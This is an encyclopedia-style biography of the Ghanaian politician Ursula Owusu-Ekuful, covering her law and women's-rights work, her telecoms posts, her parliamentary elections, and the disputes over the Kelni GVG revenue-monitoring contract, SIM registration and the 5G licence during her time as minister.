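# Ursula Owusu-Ekuful: Ghanaian lawyer, member of parliament and communications minister

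## Who is Ursula Owusu-Ekuful, and what did she do before entering Parliament?

Ursula Gifty Owusu-Ekuful (born 20 October 1964) is a Ghanaian lawyer, women's rights advocate and politician. She belongs to the New Patriotic Party (NPP) and represented Ablekuma West, in the Greater Accra Region, in Parliament from January 2013 to January 2025. She was also communications minister from February 2017 until the NPP left office in January 2025; the ministry added "Digitalisation" to its name in 2021. She was 48 when she won her seat in December 2012, and had practised law for a decade and worked in telecoms management for several years. She appears in press reports from those years as Ursula Owusu.

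Ghana elects its president and Parliament on the same day every four years. The New Patriotic Party (NPP) and the National Democratic Congress (NDC) dominate both elections, and every president since constitutional rule returned in 1993 has come from one of them. The NPP governed from 2001 to January 2009, the NDC from then until January 2017, the NPP again until January 2025, and the NDC since. These dates are relevant to both Owusu-Ekuful's working life and her political career.

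Ghana's constitution requires most ministers to be MPs, and Parliament must approve each of the president's ministerial nominees. Its Appointments Committee publishes the nominees' names, invites comments from the public, obtains confidential police reports and holds a public hearing, according to Graphic Online's *Eight ministerial nominees approved, 5 others cleared by Appointments Committee*. Citi FM's *Frimpong-Boateng, Ursula Owusu, 4 others approved* (2017) reports that Parliament approved Owusu-Ekuful as Minister for Communications on 7 February 2017. Parliament approved her again, for the renamed post, in early March 2021, as Nyabor and Opoku (2021) reported in *Dame, Ursula, 14 other ministerial nominees approved by Parliament*.

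Her life before 2013 is harder to establish. The official biographies share whole phrases, rarely give dates and sometimes contain mistakes. For example, CRS's *ICT4D 2024 Press Conference Speaker Bios*, a handout for a technology conference, wrongly gives her constituency as Ablekuma Central. MyJoyOnline reported that the committee at her 2017 hearing asked her to correct parts of her CV and expand others.

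### Law and the women lawyers' movement

Owusu-Ekuful studied law at the University of Ghana and trained for the bar at the Ghana School of Law. Parliament of Ghana's *Hon. Ursula Gifty Owusu-Ekuful*, the most reliable source for the dates of her education, lists a law degree in 1988, the professional qualification for barristers in 1990 and a certificate in project planning and management in 2004. Her profile from Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation dates her admission to the bar to October 1990. Parliament's list omits the master's degree in peace and security that the ministry says she earned at Accra's Kofi Annan centre, which trains peacekeepers.

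She then spent ten years as an associate at Akufo-Addo, Prempeh & Co., according to the ministry. Nana Akufo-Addo, who as president made her a minister in 2017, had co-founded the firm and was a prominent NPP politician during the 1990s. She therefore had a professional tie to him long before he became president, but it is unclear how close it was, because the ministry's profile doesn't describe her work or specify whether she reported to him. By 2017 she had also won two parliamentary elections and chaired the committee that wrote the social policies in the NPP's 2016 manifesto, so her time at the firm does not by itself explain the appointment.

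Alongside her practice, she was active in the International Federation of Women Lawyers (FIDA), whose Ghanaian branch runs legal aid clinics and lobbies for changes in the law. Daily Post's *FIDA-Ghana launches 20th year celebrations* quotes a branch official as saying that attendance at the clinics had grown from fewer than 60 clients in all of 1985 to more than 200 a week. The official also credited FIDA with helping to bring about the Intestate Succession Law, which improved the inheritance rights of widows and children.

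Owusu-Ekuful joined FIDA in 1990 and later served as president of FIDA-Ghana and as the federation's regional vice-president for Africa, according to Graphic Online's *FIDA honours Communications Minister Ursula Owusu Ekuful*, which does not date either post. News reports show that she was vice-president of FIDA-Ghana in early 2007 and still held that post in January 2011. She also belonged to the African Women Lawyers Association (AWLA), a network that the Ghanaian lawyer Betty Mould-Iddrisu co-founded in 1999, according to African Women in Law's *Betty Mould-Iddrisu*.

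Her advocacy is most clearly connected to the Domestic Violence Act of 2007. Both of her organisations, FIDA and AWLA, pushed for such a law. FIDA presented a draft to a group of MPs at a workshop in Sogakope, according to Daily Post's *FIDA to propose domestic violence bill*. AWLA argued in a paper to Parliament that Ghana's international commitments obliged it to legislate, as Daily Post's *Convention binds Ghana to pass Violence Bill* reported. A coalition of civil society groups ran the wider campaign and usually gets the credit for the law's passage.

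The bill first reached Parliament in November 2002 and took more than four years to pass, MyJoyOnline reported. It let courts issue protection orders, allowed the police to arrest without a warrant in some cases, and set up a fund for victims and shelters. Disagreement over marital rape caused much of the delay. Section 42(g) of the 1960 criminal code treated the consent that spouses gave at marriage as a justification for force between them, and neither could withdraw it while the marriage lasted. The original bill would have prohibited marital rape outright. Opponents objected that wives would use the clause to take their husbands to court, and a deputy attorney-general told MPs that it would break up families. The government dropped the clause and left section 42(g) in force. At the committee stage, however, a shorter clause was added, under which violence in the home is "not justified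 on the basis of consent".

Owusu-Ekuful joined the public debate over the law as vice-president of FIDA-Ghana. In an interview in Modern Ghana's *You can now rape your wife*, she argued that the new clause had in effect made marital rape a crime, because anyone, married or single, could now withdraw consent to force at any time. She had earlier thought the law would be difficult or impossible to enforce fully while section 42(g) remained. The late addition of the clause changed her mind, though she still wanted the attorney-general to repeal that section. Her reading depended on judges applying the new Act over the old code, and she said she trusted them to do so.

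Others on her side were less satisfied. The minister for women's affairs, Hajia Alima Mahama, agreed that consent would no longer be a defence but declined to tell the courts how to reconcile the two laws. Nana Oye Lithur, a human rights lawyer and AWLA executive member, pointed out that a husband convicted under the new Act faced at most two years in prison, whereas rape under the criminal code carried seven to 25. Stafford (2007) argued more bluntly in *Permission for Domestic Violence* that Parliament had given in to public pressure and left husbands free to rape their wives. The article's summary, in WLUML's *Permission for Domestic Violence*, rejects the theory that the consent clause had implicitly repealed section 42(g), partly because of how the drafting changed as the bill went through Parliament. Parliament passed the bill on 22 February 2007, and Parliament of Ghana's *Domestic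 Violence Act, 2007* (2007) gives 3 May as the date of assent.

She therefore helped make the public case for the Act, as a senior officer of an organisation that had promoted it. There is no evidence that she did more, such as drafting the bill or holding office in the coalition. The official biographies are no more specific about her other work for women. They describe her as an activist but mention no court case.

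FIDA gave her an award of excellence at its 2019 Africa congress in Abuja, Nigeria, where eight other women were also honoured. In the citation quoted by Graphic Online, FIDA thanked her for almost 30 years of work for women and children as a lawyer, advocate, MP and minister, but named no specific case or statute. Graphic Online's profile, *Ursula Owusu-Ekuful, MP Ablekuma West*, dates the award to February 2019, but Citinewsroom's *Ursula honoured by International Federation of Women Lawyers* (2019) reported it as news on 16 October, so October is more likely.

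### Running Westel

According to the ministry, she was acting managing director of Western Telesystems (Westel) from September 2005 to May 2008. Parliament lists the job without dates or the word "acting". Bussemaker (2019) describes her in the profile *Ursula Owusu-Ekuful* as the first woman to head a telecoms company in Ghana.

Westel was in poor shape when Owusu-Ekuful took over in September 2005. It had won a licence in 1996 as Ghana's second national operator, and for five years only Westel and the state-owned Ghana Telecom could sell basic telephone service. According to SIGA's *WESTEL (Zain)-Airtel (owned by GNPC)*, a company history from the state body that oversees public enterprises, Ghana Telecom at first refused to connect Westel to the national network, and service began only in late 1998. During the protected period, Westel installed fewer than 3,000 of the 50,000 lines its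 licence required. Its American majority shareholder sold its stake the same month Owusu-Ekuful took over. GhanaWeb's *GNPC assumes full ownership of WESTEL* (2005) reported that the sale left the state oil company, the Ghana National Petroleum Corporation (GNPC), as sole owner.

She had to keep the company going while the government looked for a buyer. In September 2006 she told journalists that restructuring was well advanced and that Westel would offer a full range of services by the first quarter of 2007, but she would not disclose its plans, according to GhanaWeb's *Telecom operators flex muscles* (2006). Five weeks later she collected a mobile licence from the National Communications Authority (NCA), the state regulator of telecoms and broadcasting. GHAJICT's *Westel to Operate Mobile Service?* (2006) reports that Westel had about 2,816 fixed-line subscribers, roughly one per cent of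 the market, and that she had stopped running public payphones because they lost money. Westel would be the fifth company to enter the mobile business, in which Areeba already held more than half the customers. When asked who would pay for the new network, she refused to say where the money was coming from.

For part of this time she also sat on the board of Ghana Telecom, Westel's direct competitor in fixed lines. GhanaWeb's *GT* (2006), an announcement of new management at Ghana Telecom, reported that December that her membership had raised questions of conflict of interest and that she was already leaving the board. It included no comment from her. The state owned Westel outright and controlled Ghana Telecom, which may explain how she came to hold both roles, but the two companies still competed for the same customers. A Telecoms Chamber profile lists her as a former director of Vodafone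 Ghana, probably because of this board seat, since Ghana Telecom took that name after Vodafone bought control of it in 2008.

The sale of Westel took longer than she had forecast. A government statement in MyJoyOnline's *Celtel buys Westel* describes the process. Westel had representatives on the committee that chose the sale's advisers, and ministers then negotiated with the leading bidders. Kinz Telecom, from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to pay $250 million for two-thirds of the company and extra radio frequencies for 3G mobile and wireless broadband, but it failed to produce the money, even after extensions. In July 2007 the government turned to Celtel, a subsidiary of the Kuwaiti group Zain, which paid $120 million for 75 per cent of Westel without the extra frequencies. Kinz's offer had valued the whole company at about $375 million and Celtel's at $160 million, a difference the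 government attributed mainly to the frequencies. Part of Celtel's payment went towards a $25 million penalty that Westel owed the NCA, and GNPC kept the remaining quarter of the shares.

### Zain, a dismissal and a lawsuit

Owusu-Ekuful joined the new owner as director of corporate and external affairs at Zain Ghana, in May 2008 according to the ministry and in April according to Bussemaker. The job was to represent the company to government, chiefs and the public. That November she led its managers on a visit to the Okyenhene, the traditional ruler of Akyem Abuakwa in the Eastern Region, to introduce the company and contribute to his education fund, as Daily Post's *Zain pays courtesy call on Okyenhene* reported. Zain had not yet launched its service, although it had aimed to do so in the first half of 2008, according to Light Reading's *Celtel Acquires Westel*. The mobile network she had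 promised at Westel therefore did not open while she ran that company.

Her time at Zain ended within months. The NPP lost the presidential election of December 2008, and John Atta Mills of the NDC took office on 7 January 2009. By her account, Zain dismissed her the next day, though MyJoyOnline dated the letter 9 January. MyJoyOnline also reported the company's explanation, which was that her political involvement went against its policies and that she had not agreed to give up her radio and television commentary. In GhanaWeb's *Zain sacked me a day after Atta Mills was sworn-in as president* (2021), she says she lost the job over her association with the NPP, not because of her competence or conduct. Both sides agree that politics was the cause, but they differ over whether Zain was enforcing a rule about public comment or removing an NPP figure once the party had lost power. The timing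 fits her version, though a company might well have found a partisan commentator most awkward just after a change of government.

She sued Zain in the Human Rights court, arguing that it had infringed her freedom of expression and association. The case came up at her 2017 hearing because she was about to oversee Zain's successor, Airtel. According to Citi FM's *I won't harass Airtel over my Zain lawsuit* (2017), she played down the dispute's possible effect on her dealings with the company.

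As minister, she was responsible for policy in an industry where she had run one licensed operator, sat on the board of a second and worked as an executive for the company that bought the first. Her last telecoms job had ended eight years before her appointment. MyJoyOnline noted that the Indian group Bharti Airtel had become the owner of Zain's African business. Airtel's Ghanaian arm, formerly Westel, later merged with a competitor, Tigo, in what MyJoyOnline called the country's first telecoms merger. The merger needed regulatory approval and went through in 2017, her first year as minister. The Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications now gives the merged company's name as AT Ghana.

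### From consultancy to candidacy

She was also managing consultant of N. U. Consult, which the Broadband Commission's *H.E. Mrs. Ursula Owusu-Ekuful* describes as legal, governance and gender consultants. It is uncertain when she worked there. Parliament lists the job without dates, the ministry's profile omits it, and *Her Excellency Ms Ursula Owusu-Ekuful (MP)*, a biography from the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, dates it only to before her appointment in 2017. She most likely worked there after Zain, but she could also have done so between the law firm and Westel, where the biographies leave a gap from roughly 2000 to 2005.

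After leaving Zain, she continued to comment in public, with the NDC now in government. When President Mills named eight people in a reshuffle, none of them women, she reminded the NDC that its manifesto had promised women at least 40 per cent of public posts. She told a radio station that only 17 of the government's first 79 ministers had been women, and that the number of ministers had since risen to 85 with no more women added. According to Aglanu's report, she said her NPP membership had nothing to do with the complaint.

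By January 2011 she wanted a seat in Parliament. GhanaWeb's *Ursula gears up for primaries* (2011) reported her interest in standing for the NPP, and MyJoyOnline's *Ursula fires up for parliamentary race*, a fuller version of the interview, named the constituency as Ablekuma South. Women then held 19 of Parliament's 230 seats. She welcomed the party's decision to halve its filing fee for female candidates and urged it to find strong women early and groom them for seats it could win. She thought the full fee of 16,000 cedis was a little high but defended charging one, saying that "campaigning is about money nowadays" and that anyone who could not raise it should stay out of the contest.

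## How did she win, hold and lose her seat, and what has she done since?

Owusu-Ekuful won Ablekuma West in 2012, 2016 and 2020, then lost it in December 2024 to Kweku Addo, the NDC clergyman she had beaten four years earlier. Ghanaian parliamentary candidates need the most votes in their constituency, not a majority.

### Four elections in Ablekuma West

The constituency was new in 2012, so she faced no incumbent. She received 36,975 votes, according to a Ghana News Agency report carried by Peacefmonline.

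Her next contest was the NPP primary in April 2016, which she won with 554 votes, about 64 per cent, to Roni Nicole's 317. GhanaMPs (2016) described the poll as confused, with most of the confusion coming from supporters of Theo Tetteh, a former constituency chairman who had withdrawn at the last minute. She promised afterwards to work with every faction to keep the seat.

She kept the seat that December with 34,376 votes, 2,599 fewer than in 2012, although the NPP won back the presidency. An independent took 4,484 votes, or 7.4 per cent. She told the Ghana News Agency that she hoped an NPP president would bring more resources to the area.

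In 2020 she faced Addo for the first time and won by 6,630 votes, less than half her previous lead. The table compares both results with the presidential vote in the same constituency. The 2016 presidential figures are provisional ones from Peacefmonline, and the 2020 figures come from Graphic Online's *Ursula Owusu retains Ablekuma West seat*.

| Ablekuma West | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Owusu-Ekuful (NPP) | 34,376 (56.96%) | 37,363 (54.27%) |
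| NDC parliamentary candidate | 20,976 (34.76%) | 30,733 (44.64%) |
| Her lead | 13,400 | 6,630 |
| NPP presidential candidate | 37,346 | 39,097 |
| NDC presidential candidate | 22,528 | 29,294 |

The percentages are shares of valid votes, recalculated from the candidates' counts because some published totals are inconsistent. For 2016, the five candidates' counts add up to 60,352, which gives her 56.96 per cent. A published total of 60,558 valid votes would give her 56.77 per cent. For 2020, the certified counts in Citinewsroom add up to 68,850. Some reports calculate her share from all 69,353 ballots cast, including 503 that were rejected.

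She received 2,970 fewer votes than her party's presidential candidate in 2016 and 1,734 fewer in 2020. In 2016 the NDC's parliamentary candidate also trailed his party's presidential candidate, and the independent's 4,484 votes roughly account for both gaps. In 2020 there was no such third candidate, and Addo won 1,439 more votes than the NDC's presidential candidate, so some voters probably backed the NPP for president and Addo for Parliament. Her seat was therefore less secure than the NPP's presidential vote there suggested, even before the party's national defeat.

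In 2024 her vote fell to 26,575, according to MyJoyOnline. That was 10,788 fewer than in 2020, a drop of 29 per cent. Addo would have beaten her by more than 4,000 votes with his 2020 total. Her total alone doesn't show how many former voters switched to him and how many stayed at home.

MyJoyOnline treated her defeat as part of a wider run of NPP losses. K. T. Hammond lost Adansi Asokwa by 954 votes, and Dakoa Newman lost Okaikwei South. The NPP also lost the presidency that day. A national swing against the party is probably the main reason she lost, though her lead in the constituency had already halved.

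She gave her own explanation ten months later, when she announced a bid for party office. She wrote that a "stormy face-off with ourselves and our base" had left the NPP bruised and that the NDC had "lied their way into government". In the passages the press quoted, she did not discuss her record as minister or the result in Ablekuma West.

### Women's seats and the LGBT bill

Owusu-Ekuful had long wanted more women MPs. In 2015, during her first term, a dispute over reserving places for them led to vitriolic personal attacks on her and other women in Parliament. A press report at the end of March described her as "sad" and said she would reassess her political future. She stayed and won the contested primary a year later.

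The second episode concerned the Promotion of Proper Human Sexual Rights and Ghanaian Family Values Bill, introduced in 2021. Ghana already banned gay sex, and the bill would also punish people for identifying as LGBT or campaigning for LGBT rights.

In April 2021 she had advised LGBT Ghanaians to keep their sexuality private because, she said, the public was not ready to accept same-sex relations. In November, with the bill before Parliament, she objected to its breadth. She warned that although it was meant to enforce family values, its wording might also criminalise laziness and untruthfulness, which had nothing to do with sexuality, and said the text would have to change.

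She went further at the bill's second reading in July 2023. She told MPs that there were gay people in every Ghanaian community and in Ghanaian families, and that Parliament had a duty to write laws protecting the human rights of all Ghanaians. That view is hard to reconcile with a bill that punishes people for how they identify, but it is more consistent with her 2021 advice, since someone can think the public will not accept gay people and still want the law to protect them. She did not call for legalising same-sex relations in any of these statements.

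Sam George, the NDC MP who led the bill's sponsors, argued that homosexuality was alien to Ghanaian culture and that Parliament should defend the family values most Ghanaians shared. On that view, the presence of gay people in every community was no reason to reject the bill. Parliament passed it in February 2024, but President Akufo-Addo did not sign it. George succeeded Owusu-Ekuful as communications minister in 2025 and has since defended a renewed push for the bill, saying the government can handle several priorities at once.

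### The Ursula Foundation

She launched a charity, the Ursula Foundation, at Dansoman in Accra in June 2024, about six months before she lost her seat. In *Ursula Owusu-Ekuful launches transformative foundation to empower Ablekuma West*, Awal lists its areas of work as entrepreneurship, education and literacy, sustainable livelihoods, and social protection. The planned programmes included scholarships, skills training, access to credit and support against gender-based violence.

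She called the foundation a legacy project and said that lasting progress needed apolitical strategies, because public officials could not bring about change alone. It was meant to benefit residents whatever their politics, religion or ethnic group. However, it was not fully separate from politics at the start, because she was the sitting MP and a minister, the beneficiaries were her constituents, and a general election was due that December. The head of the state export promotion agency, Afua Asabea Asare, chaired the launch and donated 100,000 cedis.

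### The bid for General Secretary

On 20 October 2025, her 61st birthday, Owusu-Ekuful announced on Facebook that she would run for General Secretary, the head of the NPP's national administration. Press reports that day identified her only by her former offices.

Her central promise was to restore confidence and unity at every level of the party, from the polling stations to the top. Welsing (2025), in *Ursula Owusu-Ekuful declares bid for NPP General Secretary position*, quotes at length from the announcement, in which she described herself as "nurtured, proven, and prepared", the campaign as a "rescue mission" and the NDC administration as a "caretaker government". MyJoyOnline (2025) reported that she saw the NPP's troubles as a necessary period of self-examination before the 2028 election. In the quoted passages, she set out an aim but proposed no specific changes to the party's rules,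 finances or methods of choosing candidates.

Mumuni (2025), in *Owusu-Ekuful joins race for NPP General Secretary*, named three other contenders for the post: the incumbent, Justin Frimpong Kodua, and two former MPs, Sylvester Tetteh and Eugene Boakye Antwi. The vote was still a long way off, because the party first had to choose its presidential candidate in January 2026 and then elect officers from the polling stations upwards, according to Graphic Online's *Ursula Owusu-Ekuful joins NPP General Secretary contest*.

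No available report says that she filed for the post or announced a withdrawal. Nominations for all national offices closed on 29 August 2026. Ghanaian Times' *NPP begins vetting of 47 aspirants* (2026) reported that 50 people had taken forms and 47 had returned them, and she was not among the three it named as not returning theirs. The party then cleared all 47, according to *NPP clears 47 aspirants for national officers’ elections* (Acquah, 2026). She therefore either filed and passed vetting or never took a form.

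The second is much more likely. allAfrica's *74.2 Percent of NPP Delegates Expect Eugene Boakye Antwi to Win* (2026) described a survey of 889 NPP stakeholders that University of Ghana lecturers published in mid-September. Asked who would become General Secretary, respondents named Antwi, Kodua and Tetteh, and the report did not mention Owusu-Ekuful. The survey was a poor forecast, since about three-quarters of respondents expected Antwi to win and only six named Tetteh. Even so, at least a few would probably have named a former cabinet minister if she had been on the ballot.

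Delegates in Kumasi re-elected Kodua on 3 October 2026 with 4,486 votes, according to Ghanamma's *Justin Kodua re-elected NPP General Secretary* (2026). Ghanamma's *2026 NPP National Executive Elections Full List Results* (2026) shows him 3,146 votes ahead of Tetteh. Reports of the result do not name Owusu-Ekuful as a candidate. She most likely gave up her bid before nominations closed, though it is unclear why.

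## What did she change in Ghana's telecoms, and why was it disputed?

As communications minister, Owusu-Ekuful brought in a system to monitor phone companies' traffic, made Ghanaians link their phone lines to their national identity cards, and backed a plan that gave one company the sole right to build a shared 5G network. The monitoring contract caused the longest dispute, and one prominent critic wants the state to investigate her over it. Her successor, Sam George of the NDC, had attacked the contract for years while in opposition.

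### The minister and the regulator

The minister sets telecoms policy, while the NCA licenses operators, assigns radio frequencies and enforces licence conditions. The NCA can change a licence in the public interest under the Electronic Communications Act of 2008, but it must first notify the holder and consider any objections.

A 2013 amendment to the communications service tax, which phone users pay on their calls and data, required the finance minister to work with the communications minister on a "common platform" for checking operators' revenue. When critics attacked the contract for the platform in May 2018, the NCA's board cited this law. It said in a statement carried in Starr FM's *Kelni GVG deal: Board members not resigning* that the two ministries had signed the contract and that the board had no authority to approve or reject it. However, the NCA's management had run the tender,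 after Owusu-Ekuful wrote to its director-general about the project in August 2017.

### The Kelni GVG contract

Ghana taxes phone use and charges a surtax on incoming international calls. Officials used to calculate the tax from call records supplied by the operators, which the government thought operators could alter to show less traffic, according to ITWeb Africa's *Ghana to go ahead with controversial telecoms revenue monitoring system*. Fraudsters also avoided the surtax with SIM boxes, devices that make international calls look like local ones.

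The state was already paying two firms to deal with these problems. The Ghana Revenue Authority (GRA) had hired Subah Infosolutions in 2010, and the NCA later hired Afriwave Telecom. Owusu-Ekuful's ministry said both had been paid "essentially for no work done". It replaced them with a single system for the two agencies, and on 27 December 2017 the communications and finance ministries signed a contract with Kelni GVG. Kelni GVG is named after Kelni Ltd, the company that bid, and its technical partner, Global Voice Group (GVG), which is registered in the Seychelles.

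Kelni GVG was to install servers in the operators' data centres and connect them to the networks. The servers would count calls, texts and mobile-money payments as they happened, so that officials could compare the totals with what the operators declared. The system would also help locate SIM boxes. Kelni GVG would run it at first and then hand it over to the state.

The Common Platform contract cost about $1.5 million a month, though some reports treat that figure as a one-off payment or add it to the contract's total price. *Ghana National RA Audit Fiasco Enters New Phase*, in the telecoms trade publication Commsrisk, quotes the terms as $1,491,225 a month for five years, or $89,473,500 in all. The ministry's 2018 statement gave the same approximate monthly cost. The $178 million cited by critics covers ten years. The launch announcement, PR Newswire's *Official Launch of the Common Platform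 for Telecom Revenue Assurance* (2018), described a five-year contract, after which the NCA would own the platform, but ITWeb Africa reported that the contract could renew automatically. It was still running in April 2025, more than five years after the launch, so a second term had evidently begun.

Franklin Cudjoe, president of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, has criticised the deal since 2018, when he argued that the operators could provide the same information themselves and that Kelni GVG relied on the same call records as Subah. In June 2024 he accused Owusu-Ekuful of paying the firm $1.5 million a month since 2018 for no work.

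That charge is hard to sustain if taken literally. In a statement of 11 June 2018, published by MyJoyOnline, the ministry said that servers were in place at all the mobile operators' data centres, and the president launched the platform that October. At her confirmation hearing in 2021, Owusu-Ekuful said it monitored 2.5 billion transactions a day. However, the contract required monthly payments to start within 30 days of signing. If the ministry kept to that schedule, it paid for several months before the system could monitor anything. Cudjoe had a better argument when he questioned whether the platform brought in enough extra revenue to justify its price.

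Owusu-Ekuful usually answered that the deal saved $1.1 million a month. That figure is the $2.6 million a month that Subah and Afriwave had cost together, minus Kelni GVG's fee, so it measures lower spending on contractors, not extra tax collected. Commsrisk objected that two overlapping contracts were a poor comparison, especially since the government had dismissed the work as worthless.

The claimed savings also left out the cost of ending Subah's contract. According to IMANI, the attorney-general warned in January 2018 that Subah had received 11 days' notice instead of the required three months and could claim against the state. In October, Citi Newsroom (2018) reported that the GRA had settled for GH¢124.4 million plus the audited value of Subah's equipment, which industry estimates put at more than GH¢100 million. At the exchange rate Commsrisk used earlier that year, the GH¢124.4 million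 alone was about $27 million, or two years of the claimed savings. Some of it may have been owed for work Subah had already done.

According to MyJoyOnline, she also told a press conference that the state had gained GH¢470 million since the first quarter of 2017 because operators were declaring their taxes properly, and that the platform was the only cause. She dated the change to 20 March 2017, when she said the new contract had come into force, but the ministries did not sign it until nine months later. According to IMANI, all that happened in March was a meeting where officials and other interested parties decided to create a common platform. Operators may have declared more because they expected closer checks, but the platform itself cannot explain an increase that began before it existed.

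IMANI also attacked the way the NCA chose the firm, calling the process a "sham" designed to favour preferred vendors. In an account published by Citinewsroom in 2018, it said the NCA had invited only four companies to bid and that none had a record in monitoring telecoms revenue. One added telecoms to its registered business only after the procurement authority had approved it as a bidder. Another named the inspection company SGS as its technical partner, but SGS denied any association with the bid. The NCA issued the bidding documents on 15 November 2017, and the ministries signed the contract six weeks later.

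Ghanaian law allows a restricted tender of this kind when only a few suppliers can do the work, or when assessing a large number of bids would take too much time and money. The NCA argued that the work was highly specialised. When MPs raised the criticisms at her 2021 hearing, Owusu-Ekuful replied that "procurement laws were followed to the letter", Citinewsroom reported. IMANI's own chronology partly supports her, since it lists approvals from the procurement authority, the central tender committee and the finance ministry. But IMANI said those bodies had approved the deal without proper checks, and that nobody had met the legal requirement to publish the award in the official procurement bulletin.

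The two sides also disagreed about whether Kelni Ltd could rely on the experience of its partner, GVG. GVG had set up similar systems in Liberia, Rwanda, Senegal and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and had held an NCA contract in 2009. IMANI argued that Kelni, as the bidder, had to qualify on its own record. If a partner's record is enough, the choice of Kelni looks much less strange, though that would not explain why the NCA invited the other three companies.

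The operators' main worry was privacy. Their trade body warned that the platform could "record, monitor or tap into the content" of calls, according to Global Voices. Owusu-Ekuful gave the operators until 11 June 2018 to let Kelni GVG connect, as 3News' *Court orders Communication Ministry to release US$89m KelniGVG contract in 7 days* reported. Two campaigners, Sara Asafu-Adjaye and Maximus Ametorgoh, went to court to stop the contract. They settled later that year after winning what IMANI described as concessions on privacy, though IMANI considered the question of value for money unresolved.

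In March 2020 President Akufo-Addo ordered operators to hand over subscribers' personal data for tracing Covid-19 contacts. A lawyer, Francis Kwarteng Arthur, then brought a privacy case against Kelni GVG, two operators, the NCA and the attorney-general. The High Court told the NCA to stop collecting the data and gave the government 14 days to delete what it held, according to Citi Newsroom's *Stop collecting personal details of mobile phone subscribers* (2021). In February 2023 the Court of Appeal upheld Arthur's damages but overturned the timetable for amending the president's order, according to a summary by MZIZI Africa. Owusu-Ekuful was not a party, and the case was about the president's order, not her award of the contract.

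George asked the attorney-general for a legal opinion on the contract in February 2025, soon after taking over the ministry. On 9 April he announced that the government would not renew it and that the NCA would audit the platform and then run it. He said the cost of monitoring had risen from 28 per cent of the revenue at the start to 84 per cent by October 2024, according to Graphic Online's *Government will not renew Kelni GVG contract over unsustainable costs*.

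Commsrisk's *Ghana Spends 84% of Inbound International Traffic Revenue on GVG Assurance Contract* says this revenue came from incoming international calls and had fallen as Africans switched to internet calling apps. If the monthly fee stayed at $1.49 million and was the only cost, George's percentages imply that this income dropped from about $5.3 million a month to $1.8 million. The contract therefore became a worse deal mainly because the state had agreed to a fixed price while its income from these calls was shrinking. But the platform also covers domestic calls and mobile money, so the 84 per cent figure doesn't account for everything the state was paying for.

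On 27 February 2026, Cudjoe said that state authorities should investigate Owusu-Ekuful over the contract. In GhanaWeb's *Why is Ursula Owusu walking around freely?* (2026), he called the deal needless and said Ghana was still paying about $1.6 million a month. The article includes no reply from her, but she had earlier said that the ministry had done the necessary due diligence and that the contract gave taxpayers value for money.

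She had faced similar demands in 2018, including calls to step aside while the state looked into the deal. George, then an opposition MP, said the president should have set up a commission of inquiry. IMANI said that year that it would take the matter to the Commission on Human Rights and Administrative Justice, which investigates abuse of office. No available report shows that any of this led to a formal inquiry into her, a criminal charge or a court finding against her over the contract. It is also unclear what the attorney-general advised in 2025.

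### SIM registration and the Ghana Card

In 2021 the ministry began a drive to link every mobile line to its user's Ghana Card, the national biometric identity card. A line registered to a known person is easier to trace if someone uses it for fraud. The ministry later introduced penalties for people who had not registered.

More than 8 million unregistered SIM cards were eventually cut off, according to Citi Newsroom. That figure counts lines rather than people, and probably includes many spare or abandoned SIMs. Still, the rule was hardest on Ghanaians without a Ghana Card, who could lose a working phone number and any mobile-money account attached to it because they lacked a document that the state itself issues.

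Registration also makes a line traceable only if the operator checks that the card details belong to the person presenting them. In a 2026 case, the Supreme Court ruled by four to one that Vodafone Ghana had breached a customer's privacy by letting a stranger use his Ghana Card details to open a mobile-money wallet. The court awarded him GH¢10,000, according to *Vodafone Ghana Breached Customer's Privacy Using Ghana Card Details*. The dissenting judge thought Vodafone had responded reasonably because it removed the number within 20 days of the customer's complaint, according to ModernGhana's *Ghana's Supreme Court Strengthens Privacy Rights in Landmark SIM Registration Case*. The court found Vodafone at fault, and there is no evidence that the stranger registered during the 2021 drive, but registration with a biometric card should have made this kind of impersonation difficult.

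### AirtelTigo, MTN and the 5G network

MTN was by far the largest mobile operator while Owusu-Ekuful was minister. In March 2021 it had 68.5 per cent of the mobile data market, against 16.7 per cent for AirtelTigo, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021*. The state took full ownership of AirtelTigo that April, after the company's foreign owners announced they were leaving Ghana. AirtelTigo had grown partly out of Westel, the company Owusu-Ekuful once ran.

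The government chose a shared network for 5G. A single company, Next Gen Infraco (NGIC), would build it and sell capacity to all the mobile operators, who would sell 5G service to the public. The main attraction of this model is that operators do not each have to pay for their own masts and equipment. The usual alternative, an auction of 5G frequencies, raises money for the state at once but tends to favour the richest bidder, which in Ghana would probably have been MTN.

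The government launched NGIC in June 2024 with two private partners, Ascend Digital and K-NET. The state, the partners, all the mobile operators and other investors were to own shares, according to Tech.Africa's *Ghana strips NGIC of its 5G wholesale monopoly* (2026). Owusu-Ekuful said the project would ensure "universal access to high-speed, secure, and seamless mobile services" and make Ghana fully digital by 2030. NGIC was to build 4,400 sites and reach 37 million customers by 2028.

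NGIC's licence made it the only company allowed to own and operate wholesale 5G infrastructure in Ghana. That gave investors some protection, but it also meant nobody else could step in if NGIC was slow. By March 2026 it had installed 49 sites, about one per cent of the target, and 43 of them were in Greater Accra. The NCA also recorded that it had fallen behind on its licence fee. Owusu-Ekuful was in office for only about the first seven months of this period, so she is not solely to blame for the slow construction, but the exclusive licence dated from her time as minister.

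On 2 March 2026, the NCA proposed removing the exclusivity. NGIC objected in writing on 1 April and put its case to the board in person on 28 May. The change took effect on 15 July, according to the National Communications Authority's *NCA Amends Wholesale 5G Licence of NGIC in the Public Interest* (2026). The NCA argued that competition would bring more investment, better service and wider access. NGIC kept its frequencies and the rest of its licence. Other operators may now be able to offer 5G without going through NGIC, though the decision did not itself license any of them to do so.

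## What part did she play in Ghana's rules and plans for cybersecurity and AI?

Owusu-Ekuful sponsored the Cybersecurity Act of 2020, which created a cybersecurity regulator and gave the communications minister considerable power over it. Her ministry also oversaw the drafting of a national AI strategy, but the cabinet apparently did not approve it while she was in office. Much of its text survives in the strategy the NDC government launched in 2026.

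### The Cybersecurity Act

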